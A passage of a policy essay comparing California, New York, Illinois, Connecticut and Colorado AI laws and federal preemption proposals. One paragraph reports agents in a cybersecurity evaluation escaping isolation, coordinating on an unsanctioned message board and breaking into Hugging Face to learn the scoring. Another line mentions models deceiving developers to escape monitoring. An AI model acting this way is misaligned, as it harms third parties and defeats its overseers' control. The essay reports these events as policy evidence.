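Newsom's criticism of the bill is only partly fair. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But the same model may answer one customer's question about recipes and another's about pathogens, and its developer cannot know in advance who will ask what. Rules limited to high-risk settings would miss a private user with a dangerous plan. Newsom's concern about small models was better founded, and the legislature later conceded in SB 53 that they might pose catastrophic risks in the future. Nathan Calvin of the Center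 for AI Safety Action Fund responded to the veto in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, warning that catastrophic threats might materialize quickly.

### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, according to a later release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's report. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill (California Legislature, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Like SB 1047, it selects models by computing power and disregards where customers use them, so either Newsom had changed his mind about regulating models by size, or other parts of SB 1047 had bothered him more.

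SB 53 requires much less. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, secures its models and decides whether to release them. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false statements about any of this.

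The legislature dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the general duty of care. Only the law's introductory findings mention "due care", and they create no obligation. A laboratory with a weak framework can therefore follow it and lawfully release a model that SB 1047 would have kept off the market. Anthropic warned in 2024 that if a law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

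One argument for the lighter approach is that safety testing changes quickly, as Anthropic also pointed out, so a legislature that prescribed particular tests might write bad ones into law. But a duty of reasonable care does not prescribe tests either, so this argument does not fully explain why the legislature dropped that duty. Published frameworks do at least allow outsiders to compare companies, and the state can punish a company that breaks its own framework.

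SB 53 kept incident reporting but weakened it. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever somebody stole a covered model. Under SB 53, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if foreign spies stole a developer's best model, the developer might not have to report it until somebody was hurt.

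Whistleblower protection also narrowed. SB 1047 covered employees generally and contractors who worked on critical risks, while the new provisions in SB 53 protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can sue over retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The maximum penalty for violating the transparency and reporting rules is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

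### The RAISE Act

In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores tried to keep more of the bill Newsom had vetoed. They introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and both houses passed it on 12 June (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025).

The June version of the RAISE Act applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing, whatever their revenue. It forbade them to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some smaller models trained with the help of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, explains that the law would have covered China's DeepSeek because of this provision.

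In December, Governor Kathy Hochul first offered to replace the bill's entire text with California's. She signed the bill on 19 December only after legislators agreed to chapter amendments. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

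The sponsors won some concessions in the negotiations, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk. But the sponsors lost the release ban and the test based on computing costs.

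Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers must give the office a statement of their ownership and contacts, and must pay its costs. Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower section.

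| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with computing costs above $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
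| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both enacted laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Both also have a gap, because a startup that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue does not count as a large frontier developer. It must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers.

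Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". That is defensible for incident reports and rulemaking, but California's law does more for employees who want to report concerns. Lapowsky thought a copy of SB 53 would be largely redundant, because the same companies already had to comply in California. It would mainly let a second attorney general punish them.

### Illinois and the return of audits

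Illinois revived the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act has the same revenue threshold as California's and New York's laws, and its reporting deadline and penalties match New York's. From 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, as Perez reported. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

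The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. This could expose broken promises that outsiders would otherwise never discover. But the Illinois law imposes no general duty of care either, so a company that promises little could easily pass its audit.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that three states' similar laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Legislators put the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40%, according to Dougherty (2026).

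### Company positions and the campaign against Bores

Parts of the industry that had fought SB 1047 came to accept SB 53 as a limit. Some people proposed it as a model for a federal law, and Bores complained that some in industry were calling it the "ceiling" on AI safety. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed aligning New York's law with California's as a way to make state rules more consistent.

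Anthropic went from guarded approval of SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53 and then to spending on elections. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes its strategy as supporting safeguards state by state. Andreessen Horowitz remained hostile, and a group it backed spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025. That August, the firm joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other investors in launching Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million.

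The fund's first prominent target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent about $8 million against him, while groups favoring AI safety rules, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent $19 million to support him. Brockman's donations show where OpenAI's president stood but do not establish the company's own position on the RAISE Act, so describing the spending as a contest between Anthropic and OpenAI slightly oversimplifies it.

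Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember, who won 39% of the vote. The money spent against Bores may have contributed to his loss, but Lasher was already the favorite and had the retiring congressman's support. A group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher's campaign, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told both camps that he would not take his cues from them.

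Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Hochul may have taken it as one. The fund's first advertisement against Bores appeared in December 2025, months before the primary but as she was deciding on his bill. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that it had scared her, while her spokesperson said that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions. The spending evidently did not deter legislators in Illinois, where the House passed the audit bill unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), less than four weeks before Bores's defeat.

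## Where the two camps meet and where they part

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember behind the RAISE Act, belongs to both camps. He signed the working group's open letter, and in January 2025 he introduced A768, the *New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act* (New York State Assembly, 2025), a discrimination bill that he based on Colorado's law. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care in lending, hiring, housing and other fields. Bores made the presumption of reasonable care harder to earn than Colorado did, by requiring an independent bias audit from an auditor on a list kept by the attorney general.

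He also wanted outside auditors for the laboratories, and said in City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations* in March 2025 that under the RAISE Act a third party would audit each laboratory's safety plan. New York enacted neither audit requirement, since A768 did not become law and the final RAISE Act omits audits.

In the same interview, Bores sorted AI bills by outlook (pessimistic or optimistic), time scale (near-term or long-term) and scope (one use of AI or AI in general). He thought most state bills were pessimistic and near-term. He called A768 near-term and general because it deals with systems that already affect consumers and covers many kinds of decision. He placed the RAISE Act among his long-term bills, along with a proposal to make developers liable for harm from advanced AI whether or not they had been careless. By this classification,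 the two camps differ mainly in when they expect harm.

Scott Wiener did not sign the letter, but in a July 2024 radio interview about SB 1047 he said that algorithmic discrimination "should be and is being addressed" (transcribed in Connecticut Public's *Calif. bill would take steps to ensure AI models won't cause catastrophic events*). He wanted California to act early on catastrophic risk because governments had ignored the harms of social media for years.

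California had separate sponsors for its bills on algorithmic discrimination and frontier-model safety, while in New York one legislator worked on both problems. Gross (2025) reported in *California v Colorado* that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had twice reintroduced a California bill on automated decisions that closely resembled Colorado's law.

### Connecticut's SB 2 and SB 5

Of the discrimination bills, Maroney's SB 2 came closest to covering both subjects. Its April 2025 version had a section on general-purpose models, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If a high-risk system could use a model, the model's developer had to give deployers, as far as feasible, the documents they needed for an impact assessment. The developer also had to help them understand the model's outputs and monitor its performance.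 Models released under open-source licenses with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were exempt.

This section would have applied to many of the same companies as a frontier bill, but the documents it required were meant to help a lender or employer find bias. A developer could have supplied all of them without testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The Senate removed the section in May, along with the duty of reasonable care. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the remaining rules on consequential decisions covered notices, explanations, correction of data and appeals.

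Lamont signed the successor, SB 5, on 27 May 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes a 39-section law that also covers companion chatbots, social media and labels for AI-generated content. Its rules on automated decisions apply only to employment and so don't cover lending. From October 2027, an employer must tell applicants and employees that it uses an automated decision tool, what data the tool analyzes and where the data comes from, but no one has to test the tool for bias.

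Employers still have a reason to test their tools, because SB 5 amends the state's human-rights law so that using one is no defense against a discrimination claim, and a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026) reports Maroney's claim that the bill would ensure that employment decisions made with AI are "fair and accurate", which overstates what a law based on notices can do.

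SB 5 also borrows the definitions of "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk" from California and New York, but only to protect whistleblowers. Frontier developers may not punish employees who report a serious danger. By January 2027, large developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and share the reports with directors every quarter (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A $1,000 penalty would not deter a company with $500 million in revenue, though a court order or bad publicity might.

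### One loan under four laws

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a $20,000 loan. Her bank scores applications with a tool that a small software company built on a large frontier developer's general-purpose model. The tool gives her a low score and the bank turns her down. The table shows what SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the two Colorado laws would require of each business.

| | Bank | Toolmaker | Model developer |
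|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed) | Reasonable care, risk program, yearly impact assessment, notice, reasons, correction, appeal | Reasonable care, documents for the bank, reports of discrimination | Disputed |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Documents on training data, limits and proper use | Probably nothing for this loan |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower channel |
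| RAISE Act, final | Nothing | Nothing | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, ownership statement |

It was unclear whether Colorado's 2024 law covered the model developer, because the law's duties applied to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model becomes part of one only when someone uses it for a decision like this one. xAI sued, evidently because it feared the law would cover its models. The bank might also have avoided the law's duties, because Colorado treated a bank as compliant if its regulators already applied AI rules that were at least as strict. Connecticut's April 2025 bill had a similar clause.

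The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles the applicant to specific reasons for a denial, so some of what the 2026 law gives her is not new for lending. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give her almost nothing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that a developer's report on a new model must list its intended uses and restrictions, so she could at least find out whether the developer had advised against using the model for credit.

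If a stranger instead asks the same model for help with a biological weapon, the bank and the toolmaker aren't involved and Colorado's laws don't apply. Any protection comes from the developer's own safeguards, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act require it to describe and follow. The two sets of laws therefore hardly overlap, even when they concern the same model. But since Colorado repealed its 2024 law, they have left a gap in the loan case, because none of them requires anyone in the chain to check whether the tool rejects one racial group more often than another.

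### The model or its use

The discrimination bills regulate uses because the same model can be harmful in some settings and not in others. A bank that uses a model to assess borrowers, for example, chooses the data and the cut-off score, and the frontier developer may never learn that the bank is using its model this way. The frontier bills regulate the developer because a person planning an attack will not comply with duties placed on users, such as writing an impact assessment.

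Both arguments are sound for the harm that each camp has in mind. They conflict only if someone proposes one method for everything, as Newsom nearly did when he faulted SB 1047 for ignoring where a system is used. The harder cases fall between the two, such as a bias that begins in a general-purpose model and appears in every tool built on it. Connecticut's discarded section on general-purpose models was meant to address this by making information pass from the model's developer to businesses that use those tools, such as lenders.

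To find out how much that matters, researchers could run the same loan applications through several tools built on one model, and then through one tool with different models inside. If the gap between racial groups depended on the model, a duty on a few laboratories would correct many tools at once. If it depended on the toolmaker's instructions and the bank's cut-off, the discrimination bills would target the right companies. For the frontier bills, researchers could test whether small, specialized models give an attacker about as much help as the largest ones. If they do, a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss much of the danger.

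### Documented and prospective harm

The evidence on both kinds of harm is more mixed than supporters of the discrimination bills often suggest. They say that algorithmic discrimination is already happening, while the harms that the frontier-model bills address are hypothetical.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment similar to the loan example. The researchers made 6,000 versions of 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying only the applicant's race and credit score, and asked commercial language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The main model was 8.5% more likely to recommend approval for a white applicant than for a Black applicant with identical finances. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval.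 Models from three leading companies showed disparities.

The study's design is strong because the applications differed only in race, so differences in income or debt cannot explain the result. But the models are now old, and the study does not show that any bank used them in this way. Telling the model to avoid bias also removed the gap in approvals. This supports regulating use, since a toolmaker could fix the problem with a one-sentence instruction. It also supports a duty to test, since a toolmaker who never looked for the gap would have no reason to add the instruction.

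The best recent evidence on the frontier side comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

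The break-in killed nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe as California and New York define it. The agents' skill at hacking is not surprising, since they were working on a hacking test, but it is worrying that they got out of the test and coordinated without permission against a company that had not agreed to take part. Loss of control is therefore a documented problem on a small scale, which weakens Bores's description of the RAISE Act as "long-term". The incident is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, which involve a human attacker and laboratory work.

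Neither case fits the usual contrast, because the mortgage study measured bias in an experiment in which no real borrower lost a loan, while the agents attacked a real company. The evidence on discrimination lacks a record of lending and hiring tools in actual use. Investigators could send matched applications to live systems, or regulators could compare approval rates among applicants with similar finances. To study catastrophic misuse, researchers could give untrained volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, and compare those who had a frontier model with those who had only the internet.

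Such studies could settle how large each risk is, but not which should come first. Legislators who care most about the number of people affected this year will start with hiring and credit, while those who give great weight to a small chance of mass death will start with AI labs. A legislature can address both risks, as Bores tried to.

### Duty of care or disclosure

In 2024 both camps wanted companies to take reasonable care, and by 2026 both had mostly settled for disclosure requirements. The Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) attributes the change to governors who found the broader bills too hard on the industry.

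Disclosure works differently for the two harms. A rejected borrower who learns about the scoring tool can correct her data or sue under older civil-rights laws. But the explanation she receives will not reveal the kind of gap the mortgage study found. The bank may truthfully cite her credit score even though the tool would have approved a white applicant with the same score. Only someone who compares many applications can see that, and a duty of care gives the bank a reason to compare them.

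A frontier developer's disclosures go to the public and the state, because there is no particular victim to notify before a catastrophe. They help only if someone with some power, such as a regulator, a large customer or the company's own staff, reads a weak safety framework and objects. With frontier models, disclosure alone is therefore a poorer substitute for a duty of care than it is in lending, where some injured people can still win compensation in court.

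The states are unintentionally starting to produce evidence on this point. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, Colorado will require only notices and explanations, and Connecticut will encourage testing through its courts. If hiring gaps don't shrink faster where audits are mandatory, the duty to test is probably not worth its cost. For frontier developers, the most useful evidence will come from the Illinois audits. If auditors keep finding violations that the published reports concealed, disclosure was not enough. If companies pass with weak safety frameworks, the case for a duty of care is stronger.

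### Federal preemption

Federal officials have tried to displace state AI laws in several ways, which threaten the two camps differently. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have affected both camps because it covered AI models and automated decision systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considers "onerous". That word could cover either kind of law, but Trump's example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and federal action since then has also targeted discrimination laws. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments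 on a proposed policy statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot cancel a statute. To block a state law, the administration has to persuade a court that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law. The administration could still pressure states that need federal money by withholding it.

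A House proposal would do nearly the reverse of the order. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office says that laws on the use or deployment of AI would survive, as would general laws. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

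In the loan example, the requirements that the bank give notice and an explanation would stand, and the model developer would be subject to a federal version of SB 53. The toolmaker's position is unclear, because Colorado requires it to document training data and a court might treat that as a rule about development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected such disputes, since many state laws do not separate building a system from using it.

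Safety groups attacked the draft. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, and called preemption a "generational mistake". He was right to worry about the ceiling, because states could not have responded to a new danger in model development until the three years were up. But the draft was stricter than most of the laws it would have replaced. Licensed auditors would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, while the Illinois auditor checks only compliance. The draft would also have required reports of some incidents before anyone was hurt, but it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include.

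That summer the sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" could support an argument that state laws already in force would survive. The bill expressly preserves state rules for deployers, so it poses little threat to supporters of algorithmic-discrimination bills.

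Congress had passed none of this by the end of November 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats take control of the House in January, and on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Technology companies still want a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes their side as having lost in both the Senate and Connecticut.

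A federal floor would suit the states, but somebody would have to decide which state laws exceed it. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than the 15 days in the June draft. California's law is harder to rank because it gives employees an anonymous reporting channel, which the draft lacked, but requires no audit. If judges compared the laws clause by clause, California could keep its channel and developers would also face federal audits. If they compared whole laws, California might lose the channel because its law was weaker in other respects.
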